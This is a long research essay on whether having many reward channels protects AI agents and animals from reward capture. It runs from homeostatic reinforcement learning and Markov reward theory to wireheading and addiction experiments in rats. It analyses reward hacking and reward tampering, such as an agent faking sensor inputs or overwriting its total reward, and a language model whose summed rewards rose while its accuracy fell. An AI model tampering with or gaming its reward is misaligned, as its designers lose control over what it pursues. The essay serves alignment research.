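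Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising total deviation from the set points, as long as the animal discounts the future. They compare the problem to an hour's hill walk with a fixed start and finish, where the aim is to spend as little time as possible high up. A walker who gives more weight to the near future goes down quickly and stays at the bottom. Without discounting, the climbs and descents cancel out and the total depends only on the start and finish, so an animal that nearly starved along the way would score as well as one that stayed safe.

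With squares, thirst makes no difference to the reward for a meal. Keramati and Gutkin use values with $n > m > 1$, which let one need weaken the others. If $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, for example, the reward for the first meal is 5 when the animal isn't thirsty but only about 2.9 when its thirst is 3. They cite animal experiments in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

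Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, tested a reward of this type on a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints. The animal walked around a walled area with red and blue food, each supplying a different nutrient. The reward was 100 times the fall in squared distance from the set points, minus small costs for bad posture and effort, and a standard scalar algorithm learned from it. The trained animals balanced the two nutrients in ways that biologists have recorded in real animals, and changing the weight on each nutrient changed the balance. The algorithm didn't need a vector reward for this, but the animal could sense its two nutrient levels separately, so its senses supplied the information that the scalar left out.

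Satiation depends on an accurate measure of need. Digestion takes time, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain computes reward from an estimate, based on taste, of what a mouthful will do for the body. They use this to explain an old experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not a key that put the same amount straight into their stomachs. Artificial sweetener makes the same estimate too high. In the example above, a fake meal that tasted real would leave hunger at 3, so it would give a reward of 5 every time.

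An animal that learns from the after-effects can correct such a mistake. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) add this learning to the model by letting each experience move the estimate towards the real effect. If the estimate moved halfway each time, the reward for the fake meal would be 5, then 2.75, then about 1.4. They fitted the model to the choices of salt-deprived rats, which prefer sodium to potassium but don't distinguish sodium from lithium, since the two taste alike to them. The fitted model also reproduced how the rats' dopamine response to sodium falls as they get enough of it.

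### Goals that no scalar reward can express

Homeostasis fits into a scalar, but some goals don't. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* sets out exactly which ones do. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and asks when a Markov reward can represent them. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest experience and not on everything that came before. Such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

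- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** An agent that prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers the apple to the chocolate.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads.
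- **Continuity.** For the same agent, some weighting of the coin makes a gamble between the apple and the chocolate exactly as good as a certain banana.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same experience in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor and changes nothing else.

The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. By themselves they guarantee a scalar reward, but it may depend on the whole history. The last one is also required for a reward that needs no memory.

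*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that Markov rewards can't express some tasks. One of its counterexamples amounts to an instruction to act differently in two rooms, for example by turning left in either one and right in the other. If the agent passes through each room once, left and right give rewards of $a$ and $b$ in the first room, and $c$ and $d$ in the second. The totals for the two acceptable plans, $a+d$ and $b+c$, would both have to be higher than $a+c$ and $b+d$, which is impossible because each pair of totals adds up to $a+b+c+d$. The problem disappears if the agent can remember in the second room what it did in the first.

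Hamidi and Deacon argue that the real obstacle to a scalar reward is the form of a drive. Because bodily variables have lethal limits, they say, a drive is often a condition to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. Their example is gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget.

An example shows why this breaks the independence axiom. An animal's goal is to find as much food as it can while keeping its average daily risk of death at or below 5%. A near patch offers 4 units of food at a 5% risk, a far patch offers 10 units at a 10% risk, and the burrow offers no food and no risk. The animal prefers the near patch because the far patch is over the limit. But suppose it tosses a coin each morning, stays in the burrow on heads, and goes to a patch on tails. Choosing the near patch then gives it an average of 2 units of food at a 2.5% risk, while choosing the far patch gives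 it 5 units at a 5% risk. Both are within the limit, so it now prefers the far patch. Under the independence axiom, adding the same chance of staying in the burrow to both options should not change which one it prefers.

A penalty for risk doesn't reproduce this goal. The coin toss is the best plan under the limit, but no penalty makes it the single best plan. If the penalty for each percentage point of risk is less than 1 unit of food, the animal goes to the far patch every day, and if it is more, the animal never leaves the burrow. At exactly 1, going every day, never going and tossing the coin all score the same.

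Hamidi and Deacon's argument is weaker as a claim about animals than as mathematics. The reversal happens because the limit applies to average risk, whereas a body's lethal limits apply to actual outcomes. A scalar can represent death as a very bad outcome. The animal would then accept a tiny chance of death for enough food, as real animals do whenever they leave the burrow.

But limits do matter for capture. Suppose a fault makes the far patch register as 1,000 units of food. With a penalty of 2 units per percentage point of risk, the animal would now go there every day. With the limit, it would still go only half the time, because the limit on risk stays the same however much food it expects. This would protect the animal only as long as its estimate of the risk stayed accurate.

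Goals that a scalar reward cannot express are common in a mathematical sense. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that scalar Markov rewards can express "almost no" tasks in several broad classes, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks. The proof concerns all possible tasks in those classes, so it leaves open how many of the goals that people or animals actually have are inexpressible. Vector rewards can express more. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), some vector reward can characterise any set of acceptable deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that this extra range requires violating at least one of the five axioms, so someone who regards them all as requirements of rationality will not see it as a gain.

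### Separate accounts for separate rewards

Even when a weighted sum describes a goal perfectly, an agent can benefit from keeping the parts separate. *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (Byrnes, 2021) proposes that designers give the agent the components of reward separately instead of adding them up first. As in the Reward Bases model of the brain, the value function would learn a separate prediction for each component, and the agent would add up the predictions only to compare plans. The part of the system that learns which actions to consider would still learn from the total reward. An agent built this way would at first behave exactly like an agent with a scalar reward.

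The difference is in what a system's designers can see and change. Suppose a plan has a value of 9. In a scalar system, the value function outputs only that total. If the system predicts each reward separately, the designers might find that 8 of the 9 comes from expected praise and 1 from completing the task, even if the praise is many steps away.

Designers could also switch off a component, such as the desire for admiration. If the agent predicted each component separately, they could leave admiration out of the sum, and every plan would lose that part of its value at once. The agent might still think of telling a joke out of habit, but the idea would no longer be attractive. The change is slower in Byrnes's example of an alien who removes a person's desire for admiration. Her next joke goes down well but she feels nothing, so after a few more she stops telling jokes. Much later she stops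 watching football, which she had taken up, without realising it, to fit in with her friends. This takes so long because her old predictions have to be unlearned one step at a time.

Byrnes guessed that the extra predictions would add only a few per cent to the computation, whereas learning a separate policy for each component would multiply it. He presented the idea as brainstorming, and readers pointed out that similar methods already existed. One was successor features, which also let an agent re-evaluate its options when the rewards change. Another reader objected that an agent that plans with a model of the world would adapt at once anyway, because it could work out that admiration no longer brought reward, though Byrnes did not fully agree.

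Separate accounts help prevent a hijack only if someone uses them. If the agent adds up its predictions, a faked component raises the total just as much as it would in a scalar system. The designers could notice that nearly all the value came from one source and remove it, or replace the sum with a different rule. Byrnes mentions taking the minimum, so that the agent acts only if every component favours the plan, and under that rule the animal would go to the marsh.

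An agent that adds twenty rewards at fixed weights can therefore have less protection against reward capture than an agent with only hunger and thirst. If one of the twenty rewards becomes available without end, it doesn't shrink with use, no limit caps it, and the total doesn't show which reward is adding to it. Satiation, limits and separate tracking of each reward can each help with one of these problems, but adding another reward at a fixed weight doesn't help with any.

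## When does one captured channel take over the whole agent?

Even at fixed weights, extra rewards give an agent more to lose by chasing only one of them. A small model shows how much this helps and when it stops helping. The model is the author's own unpublished illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

An agent has five reward channels, for food, water, rest, company and play. Tending each one takes a fifth of the day and pays 1, so an ordinary day pays 5. Then a hijack becomes available in the food channel. By spending the whole day on some useless activity, the agent can make this channel pay $H$ instead of 1, but the other four channels then pay nothing. If the agent adds up its rewards and picks the larger total, it chooses the hijack when

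$$H > 5.$$

An agent with only the food channel gives up just 1, so it chooses the hijack when $H > 1$. Competition from other channels raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. A hijack worth 3 would capture the agent with one channel but not the agent with five, and a hijack worth 6 would capture both.

The threshold depends on how much reward the agent gives up, not on how many channels it has. A single channel that gave a reward of 5 on an ordinary day would protect the agent just as well as five channels that each gave 1. Extra channels help when the strength of a hijack depends on the normal reward from the hijacked channel. If the hijack multiplies that reward, the multiplier must exceed 5 for an agent with five equal channels, but only 1 for an agent with a single channel.

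Unequal channels give less protection. If food provided 6 of the 10 units of reward in an ordinary day, a hijack that doubled the food reward would yield 12 from food alone, more than the ordinary day's total. An agent with one dominant reward and nineteen minor ones could therefore be almost as exposed as an agent with only one reward. This is why Byrnes, in his plan for a reward button, wanted the AI's other rewards to be small or absent.

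### Caps, growing needs and spare time

Suppose the food channel can never give more than 2 a day. The agent with several channels would then lose reward by hijacking it all day, because it would give up 5 to get 2. The same cap wouldn't deter the agent with one channel, which would give up 1 to get 2. The cap works here only because the other channels together are worth more than the capped one.

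Amodei and colleagues considered capping rewards as a defence against reward hacking. They found that a cap can block strategies with a tiny chance of an enormous reward, but can't stop a cleaning robot from shutting off its vision. They added that designers might have to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step. A cap also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the behaviour with the highest reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports learners that settled on an exploit with capped reward even though solving the task would have given them more.

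Needs that grow with neglect give a different kind of protection. Suppose each neglected need lowers the agent's reward by 1 on the first day, 2 on the second and so on, so that the combined loss from the four needs grows by 4 each day. A hijack worth 10 then affects the agent's total reward as follows.

| Day in a row on the hijack | Hijack pays | Neglected needs cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
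| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | −2 |

An ordinary day still yields a reward of 5, so the hijack is no longer the better option on day two. Without the growing penalties, it would have yielded 10 every day and remained the better option permanently.

The agent need not give up the hijack altogether, though. If one ordinary day clears the accumulated penalties, the best plan is to alternate hijacked and ordinary days, for an average reward of 5.5 a day. If the hijack is worth 20, the best plan is to spend two days out of three on it, for an average of 11. In this kind of partial capture, a stronger hijack takes up a larger share of the agent's time. But no finite hijack can take up all of it permanently, because the penalty for neglect eventually exceeds any fixed reward. This protection depends on the agent continuing to register the neglected needs, so a hijack that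 also dulled them, as some drugs dull pain, would weaken it.

So far we have assumed that the hijack takes up the whole day. If it took only two-fifths of the day, the agent would give up its real meals and one other activity, so the hijack would need to yield a reward only a little above 2. The agent would still attend to its other three needs.

A hijack that takes a few seconds doesn't conflict with the other channels, because the agent can use it every morning and then carry on with its day. It is harmless if a real meal still adds 1 to the food channel afterwards, since the agent then eats as before. But if the hijack holds the channel at its maximum, a real meal adds nothing, and the agent goes on drinking, sleeping and seeing its friends while it starves. Having several channels still helps here, even though none of them outweighed the hijack, because the other four continue to guide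 the agent's behaviour. An agent whose only channel was stuck at its maximum would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

### When the hijack reaches the total

All of these protections act before the channels are summed. Suppose instead that the agent can set the total directly to 100. An ordinary day gives a reward of 5 and the hijack gives 100, whatever the separate channels contain. The cap on food makes no difference, because the reward no longer comes from the food channel. The neglected needs may subtract 8 on the second day and 12 on the third, but the hijack overwrites the sum that includes those penalties. An agent with fifty channels would be no safer than an agent with one, unless its ordinary days gave more than 100.

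Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of hijack with a chess-playing agent. A judge looks at the board and gives a reward $\check{r}$ of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent receives

$$r = d(\check{r}),$$

where $d$ stands for whatever happens to the reward on its way from the judge to the agent. Normally $d$ leaves the number alone. If the agent modifies its sensor to report a win every time, $d$ returns 1 for any input, and the result of the game no longer affects the reward. The judge could have computed $\check{r}$ from a single fact about the board or from a hundred, and the outcome would be the same.

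A cap on the total doesn't solve the problem either. If the total can't exceed 5, the hijack pays 5 every day, while the agent sometimes fails to find water or company on an ordinary day and gets less. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a general version of this. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ again makes later rewards count for less. One action always produces an observed reward of 1, and the expected reward from honest work is at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1. Taking the faking action forever is worth

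$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Doing one step of honest work first, and faking from then on, is worth at most

$$r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The difference is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is positive, so even one honest step loses reward. The number of channels doesn't appear in the proof. But the proof assumes that faking is always possible and always works. It also describes the policy that maximizes observed reward, and a real learner may never find that policy.

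Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, demonstrated this in a web browser. His agent searches a small maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile modifies the agent's sensors so that every later reward reads as about $10^{16}$, roughly the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. If an agent simply added up its reward channels, it would need about $10^{16}$ other channels, each giving a reward of 1, to match this one.

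The agent plans six steps ahead. It explores the maze normally until the second tile is within six steps, then stops looking for the dispenser and goes straight to the tile. After that it no longer pursues anything useful, since "every action is bliss". Aslanides designed the maze to illustrate wireheading, so the result doesn't show how often agents would find such a tile in practice, but it does show that an agent can look well behaved only because the tile that would hijack it is still beyond its planning range.

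### False inputs and altered functions

Everitt and colleagues distinguish altering the reward function from corrupting its inputs. This is different from the distinction between hijacking one channel and hijacking the total. They count changes to the function's output as tampering with the function, which includes setting the total to 100. But an agent can also alter a reward function without gaining control of the total.

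They show this in a variant of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The reward is now

$$R_t = w_{\text{diamond}} \times \text{diamonds} + w_{\text{rock}} \times \text{rocks},$$

where both counts refer to the goal area. Diamonds should have a weight of +1 and rocks a weight of −1, but the weights start out the wrong way round. Walking over a tile that represents the user corrects them. Walking over either of two other tiles flips the weight on diamonds or on rocks. The best policy for a standard agent is to make both weights +1 and then collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the intended reward is −1 and the agent receives 3. It has tampered with its reward function, yet it still has to push stones around to get any reward.

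False inputs can affect one channel or all of them. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, like pictures taped to a camera lens. This raises only the diamond count. A "delusion box", which Everitt and colleagues take from earlier work, surrounds the agent and its reward function and controls every input. The reward function still adds up its channels correctly, but all of them are false. In the five-channel model, such an agent could give itself false signals of food, water, rest, company and play, so no neglected need would register.

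| | Affects one channel | Affects the total |
|---|---|---|
| **False inputs** | Fake diamonds on the camera lens | A delusion box that controls every input |
| **Altered function** | Flipping the weight on rocks | Overwriting the final score |

Other channels can compete with the hijacks in the left-hand column but not with those in the right-hand column. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) lists several parts of a reward process that an agent might interfere with, including the observations, the code that computes the reward and the memory location that stores the result. Judging an agent's exposure would require working out how many channels pass through each part.

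Everitt and colleagues mention a natural limit on false inputs. If the agent and its reward function share a camera, covering the lens also blinds the agent, which may need to see to earn later rewards. Having several channels strengthens this limit when the agent fakes only one, since a blinded agent would also struggle to find water and company. The limit disappears if the agent can fake everything or if the reward function has its own camera.

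The way an agent evaluates its plans can also protect it from a hijack of the total, even if it has no competing channels. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that judges every future by its current reward function. If such an agent considers setting its total to 100, it predicts a day without food, water, rest, company or play, which its current reward function scores as 0 instead of 5. With only one channel, the score is 0 instead of 1. In both cases the agent rejects the plan, for the reason Tomasik gave informally.

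On the grid with adjustable weights, one version of this design keeps its mistaken reward for rocks by avoiding the user who would correct it. Another version ignores the effects of future changes to its reward function and collects diamonds as intended. Neither version is safe from false inputs, because its current reward function would score a convincing fake as highly as the real thing. To address this, Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, because an agent that has taped diamonds to its lens can still know that they are fake.

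### More channels, more ways in

Extra channels could also make capture more likely, because each one is another thing that can go wrong. Suppose that every channel has an independent 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. An agent with one channel has a 10% chance of being exploitable. With five channels, the chance of at least one flaw is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

The agent with five channels would be about four times as likely to be captured as the agent with one if every hijack were strong enough to outweigh all the other channels. But if every hijack gave a reward between 1 and 5, only the agent with one channel would be at risk.

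Real flaws would probably vary in how much reward they give. Suppose that half of the hijacks give 3 and half give 10, and that each takes a whole day, so the agent can't combine them. Either kind captures the agent with one channel, so its risk stays at 10%. The agent with five channels is captured only by a hijack that gives 10. Each channel has a 5% chance of containing one, so the total risk is about 23%. If only one hijack in ten gave 10, the total risk would be about 5%. The two agents face the same risk when about one hijack in five gives 10. Whether extra channels help therefore depends on how often a flaw gives several times the normal reward. If a hijack lets the agent set its own score, there is no obvious reason the reward would stop at 3.

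Adding rewards can give an agent more ways to collect reward without doing its main task, as a training run in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) shows. Verma trained a language model that answers questions by searching, using a sum of five rewards. The total climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell, because the model could collect the rewards for good behaviour whether or not its answer was right. Verma's solution was to give those rewards only when the answer was correct. A similar rule in the five-channel model would reward food only on days when the agent also drank, so an all-day hijack of the food channel would produce no reward.

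Verma also reports a comparison in which training on answer accuracy alone collapsed, while training on several rewards did not. These are one engineer's runs on a few processors, so they are better evidence that both outcomes can happen than of how often either does.

The chance that all the channels fail together is much smaller, at least if their flaws are independent. With five channels it is

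$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

or 1 in 100,000. This figure is irrelevant to an agent that adds up its rewards, because one strong hijack is enough to capture it. It matters if the agent goes by its worst-off objective. A day on the food hijack then scores 0, however large $H$ is, because the other four channels pay nothing. To get a high score without tending its needs, the agent would have to fake all five. (The same rule is fragile in another way, since a single broken sensor that always reads 0 would make every possible day look equally bad.)

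But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose all five channels run on one computer, and the agent has a 10% chance of getting into it. If that gives it access to every channel, all five fail together in 10% of cases, ten thousand times as often as if their flaws were independent. Amodei and colleagues' caution about combining several rewards applies here. Five scores from the same grader could share a weakness even without a break-in, because a phrase that impressed the grader might raise all five.

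### Diverse goals as a defence

The best-developed case that having many drives protects against reward capture comes from a debate about proxy failure. Proxy failure happens when pursuing a measure pulls it away from the goal it stands for. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, begin with Hanoi in 1902, where the colonial government paid a bounty for rat tails and some residents started breeding rats. They argue that the brain faces the same risk, because it uses dopamine signals as a measure of what is good for the organism, and a drug can raise those signals directly.

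Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, reply that diversity in the brain's decision-making systems is "a central defense" against this. They cite the separate circuits of the hypothalamus and the many goals that people learn on top of basic drives. Each goal is an imperfect measure of evolutionary fitness, but a balance of goals approximates fitness better than any single goal pursued to excess. They compare the striatum to a parliament that arbitrates between the goals, and describe addiction as a state in which the system gets stuck on one. They extend the idea to AI by recommending many systems with different objectives, which differs from giving one system many rewards.

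The commentary by Kurth-Nelson and colleagues contains no model or data, but the five-channel model shows what their claim requires. The hijack has to affect one goal before the brain combines them, and it must leave the other goals working. The goals also have to fail separately. Most importantly, the brain has to limit how much influence one goal can have. In a plain sum, a goal with a reward of 1,000 has a thousand times the influence of a goal with a reward of 1, however many other goals there are. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues call the arbitration dynamic, which could mean that neglected needs gain influence over time or that satisfied ones lose it. Either would supply the missing limit, but then the limit would be what stops a strong hijack from taking over, and two goals with such a limit could resist it better than twenty without one.

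John and colleagues give a reason to doubt that hijacks stay confined to one goal. They argue that any system that consistently picks the better of two options must be able to rank all its options, and that such a ranking implies a single scalar measure, even if it summarises many inputs. In their account, drugs that act on dopamine manipulate the "currency" in which the brain makes its ordinary decisions. If that is right, a drug acts on something close to the total, and having many drives feed into that total offers much less protection.

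But consistent choice doesn't require the scalar to exist as a physical signal. John and colleagues allow that the measure may be implicit, so researchers have to infer it from a set of choices. Economists can work out how much a shopper values apples in terms of pears without assuming that any one cell in her brain stores the number. If the brain never computes the total in one place, a drug can't overwrite it. The drug would have to change many separate comparisons, or act on a signal such as dopamine that affects most of them at once.

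## In animals and people, do other needs hold back a hijacked reward?

If a drug or an electrode could set the brain's total reward directly, no alternative would tempt an animal away from it. If the drug or electrode only makes one option look very good, the animal should still choose a better one. Experimenters have tested this since the 1960s by offering animals an alternative at the same time. Their results seem contradictory. Some rats starved beside a lever that delivered food, while others turned down cocaine for sweetened water.

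### Brain stimulation for an hour or all day

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever for a brief electrical pulse to certain parts of the brain. The rats were offered no other reward, so the experiment couldn't show that a rat with an electrode cares about nothing else, though people often retell it that way.

In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation. The rats could eat only during that hour, but some spent it on stimulation and neglected the food lever to the point of starvation. A year earlier, however, Valenstein and Beer had given rats a stimulation lever day and night, with food and water always available. Those rats pressed the lever a great deal but still ate, drank, slept and kept up their weight.

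The schedule changes how much stimulation a rat gives up to eat. Suppose a rat needs 20 minutes a day to eat. Eating takes up a third of its time with the stimulation lever if it has the lever for one hour a day, but less than 2% if it has the lever for 24 hours, and in that case it can go back to pressing as soon as it has finished. In terms of the five-channel model, the hijack takes the whole day in the one-hour experiment and leaves plenty of spare time in the 24-hour experiment.

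That doesn't fully explain why a starving rat would give up food for stimulation, since starving should be worse for it than losing a third of its pulses. Timing may be part of the answer, because the pulse arrives at once, whereas much of a meal's benefit comes during digestion and the worst of the hunger comes after the hour is over. The two experiments differed in more than the schedule (for example, one group had to work for its food), so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

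### Cocaine against food, sweet water and company

Cocaine's reputation for overriding all other needs comes in large part from experiments on monkeys. Aigner and Balster reported in 1978 that rhesus monkeys, offered a choice between cocaine and food every 15 minutes for eight days, chose cocaine almost every time and lost weight. In 1985 Bozarth and Wise reported on rats given unlimited access to cocaine or heroin for 30 days. Ninety percent of the cocaine group died, some after losing nearly half their body weight. In the heroin group 36% died, but the rats generally kept grooming themselves and maintained their weight.

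Cocaine suppresses appetite, so a rat on cocaine has a strongly hijacked reward and less hunger to hold it back. Heroin seems to have disrupted the rats' other needs less.

More recent experiments have offered better alternatives than dry food, with very different results. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between two levers eight times a day, ten minutes apart. One lever delivered 0.25 mg of cocaine into a vein. The other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Both levers withdrew after each choice, so a rat could not have both rewards. Before the choices began each day, the rats could try each lever twice, so they knew what each one delivered.

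Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred saccharin. In the main group of 43, the preference was statistically reliable by the second day. These rats chose cocaine about 16% of the time on average, or some three doses a day including the trial doses. Lenoir and colleagues contrast this with the 30 or so doses that rats take in the same amount of time when cocaine is freely available. But this comparison exaggerates saccharin's effect, because the procedure allowed at most ten doses a day.

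Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the dose that causes convulsions, did not change the rats' preference for saccharin, so a low dose does not explain the result. Saccharin's faster effect does not explain it either, because cocaine takes about six seconds to act and the rats still preferred saccharin when it came 18 seconds late. An existing cocaine habit also made little difference. Eleven rats first had six hours of daily access to cocaine for 18 days, and their intake more than tripled, from about 7 mg to 26 mg a day. When they then got the choice, none of them ended up preferring cocaine.

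The preference for saccharin held even in rats that were on cocaine at the time. Ten rats could take as much cocaine as they liked for an hour, then had to choose between cocaine and saccharin. They pressed steadily for cocaine during the hour and switched to saccharin when it became available. An hour of cocaine had not left them stuck on one goal, the state that Kurth-Nelson and colleagues identify with addiction.

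Lenoir and colleagues offer several reasons why the monkeys behaved differently. The food in most of the monkey experiments was not very sweet, and in some it took ten times as much work to get as the cocaine. Rats also preferred cocaine when the alternative was plain water. But in one study without that difference in effort, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet. Either the pellet was too small or monkeys are more susceptible to cocaine than rats are, and the evidence doesn't show which.

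Another limitation of the saccharin result is that the rats weren't hungry or thirsty when they chose, because they had free access to food and water in their home cages. Saccharin also meets no bodily need, so the experiment largely compared one hijacked reward with another. (Sugar worked just as well.) The result shows that another reward can be stronger than cocaine, but not that hunger or thirst would protect a rat.

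A rival reward can hold back a drug only if getting it doesn't take too much effort. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes an experiment in which researchers gradually raised the number of presses needed for sweet water, up to 16 times the number needed for cocaine, until the rats' preference switched from sweet water to cocaine. This is what we would expect if the rats were weighing the two rewards against each other.

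*Persistent palatable food preference in rats* (Venniro, 2015) found that most rats strongly preferred tasty food pellets to methamphetamine. How much a rat's drug intake had escalated beforehand did not predict its choice.

Social contact is closer to a real need than saccharin is. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018) let rats choose between a lever that delivered an infusion of heroin or methamphetamine and one that opened a door to another rat. NIDA, the US drug research institute whose laboratory ran the study, reports in its summary *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) that the rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine and showing behaviour that resembles human addiction.

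Choosing company also affected how much the rats wanted the drug later. Rats usually seek a drug more after some weeks without it. When the experimenters simply took the methamphetamine away, presses in a half-hour test rose from about 25 on the first day to about 38 on day 15 in females, and from about 15 to 35 in males. Rats that had given up the drug for company pressed about 20 times on both days.

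But company protected the rats less when it came late or when they were punished for choosing it. Venniro, Panlilio and colleagues (2021), in *The protective effect of operant social reward on cocaine self-administration*, extended the work to cocaine and again found that the protection depended on delay and effort. Rats that had all looked alike began to differ once the door opened later or took more presses to open (NIDA, *Hot Off the Press*, 2021). If company had always been immediate and easy to get, an experimenter might have concluded that no rat was vulnerable.

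The 2019 review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* notes that most experiments on drug-taking offer an animal only the drug or nothing. It concludes that the vast majority of animals reject drugs when given broader choices. Alcohol is an exception. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* reports that rats almost exclusively chose alcohol over another rat. Both sexes did so, whether the other rat was familiar or not and whether the subjects lived in groups or alone. A second laboratory independently found the same preference.

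Strangely, social contact was a stronger reward than heroin but a weaker one than alcohol. The earlier experiments delivered drugs into a vein, so the route may matter. Alcohol may also compete partly as a food, because it supplies calories. The heroin result therefore doesn't show that social contact protects against drugs in general.

In a 2026 paper, *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, rats spent ten days learning to take cocaine or heroin. In a later relapse test, contact with young rats reduced their drug seeking. Rats would also work to activate the neurons that had responded to this contact. The paper argues that social reward and drug seeking involve different groups of neurons within the same dopamine region. If so, a drug doesn't simply take over a single shared signal there.

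### Where drugs enter the reward system

A meal affects dopamine through sensors in the mouth and gut, and the effect changes as the animal fills up. Cocaine acts further along the same path. Dopamine neurons normally take back much of the dopamine they release, and cocaine blocks this uptake, so dopamine builds up in the ventral striatum whether or not the animal needs anything. Other drugs reach the dopamine system by other routes, but like cocaine they can raise dopamine without meeting a need, so there is no need whose satisfaction would end the reward.

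In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013), Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues let mice press a lever to turn on a laser that made their dopamine neurons fire. Mice press less for food as they get full, but their pressing for the laser did not decline. Their appetite for stimulation was still limited. When the experimenters changed the number of presses needed for each stimulation, the mice adjusted their rate of pressing to match, which suggests that they were keeping stimulation at a roughly constant rate.

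Skipping satiation removes one of the protections in the five-channel model. A stronger possibility is that drugs also corrupt learning, so that their predicted value keeps rising. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish turned this idea into a model that became very influential. It starts from the standard prediction error, which shrinks as an animal learns to expect an ordinary reward. Redish assumed that a drug adds a surge of dopamine $D$ that no expectation can cancel:

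$$\delta = \max\big(r + \gamma V(x') - V(x) + D,\; D\big).$$

The first term in the brackets is the usual error with the surge added. The second keeps the error from ever falling below $D$, however much reward the animal already expects.

Suppose each error moves the prediction by half the error's size, as in the earlier juice example. One animal gets an ordinary reward worth 2, and another gets a drug that causes a surge of 2 but has no other benefit.

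| Times taken | Predicted value of the ordinary reward | Predicted value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 10 | about 2 | 10 |

The estimated value of the ordinary reward levels off at its true value, while the drug's rises by 1 with each use, without limit. A competing reward worth 5 would beat the drug at first, tie with it after five uses and lose from then on. A reward worth 500 would also lose, only later. If this model were right, having many drives would only delay capture, as long as the animal kept taking the drug.

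The choice experiments count against the prediction that repeated use will raise the value of cocaine above that of other rewards, whatever those rewards were worth at first. Lenoir and colleagues note that most theories of cocaine addiction, including computational ones, make this prediction. The rats with 18 days of extended access had taken hundreds of doses and still chose saccharin. Another 24 rats had learned to prefer the cocaine lever while the other lever gave nothing. When the other lever began to give saccharin, most of these rats switched to it within days.

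The model could still be right if the surge is small and the rats hadn't taken enough cocaine, which is hard to rule out with any experiment of finite length. But one of the model's predictions doesn't depend on the size of the surge. Suppose a rat learns that a light predicts cocaine, and the experimenter then adds a tone to the light. With an ordinary reward, the rat would learn little about the tone, because the light already predicts the reward and leaves no error to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. In Redish's model, cocaine always produces an error, so the rat should learn about the tone as well.

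Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that blocking occurs with cocaine, so expectation can cancel at least much of cocaine's teaching signal. In a later nicotine experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, however, blocking was missing in the rats that responded most for the drug. The model may describe some animals, or some drugs, better than others. In 2008, Redish and two co-authors proposed a broader account, in which addiction can arise from several different weaknesses in how the brain makes decisions.

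The saccharin results also bear on the idea that dopamine is the brain's common currency. Lenoir and colleagues pooled measurements from 18 earlier papers and found that cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum far more than sugar or saccharin does. If rats compared their options by the amount of dopamine there, they should strongly prefer cocaine. To explain why they don't, Lenoir and colleagues suggest that receptors may become less sensitive when flooded with dopamine, or that sweetness may act through a different pathway, perhaps one that uses the brain's own opioids. Cocaine also activates stress pathways, which would lower its overall value, though this explanation fits poorly with the rats that had taken a lot of it and no longer hesitated to press the lever. On any of these accounts, raising dopamine is a powerful hijack, but it doesn't directly set the total value a rat uses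 to choose.

### Animals that accept a shock

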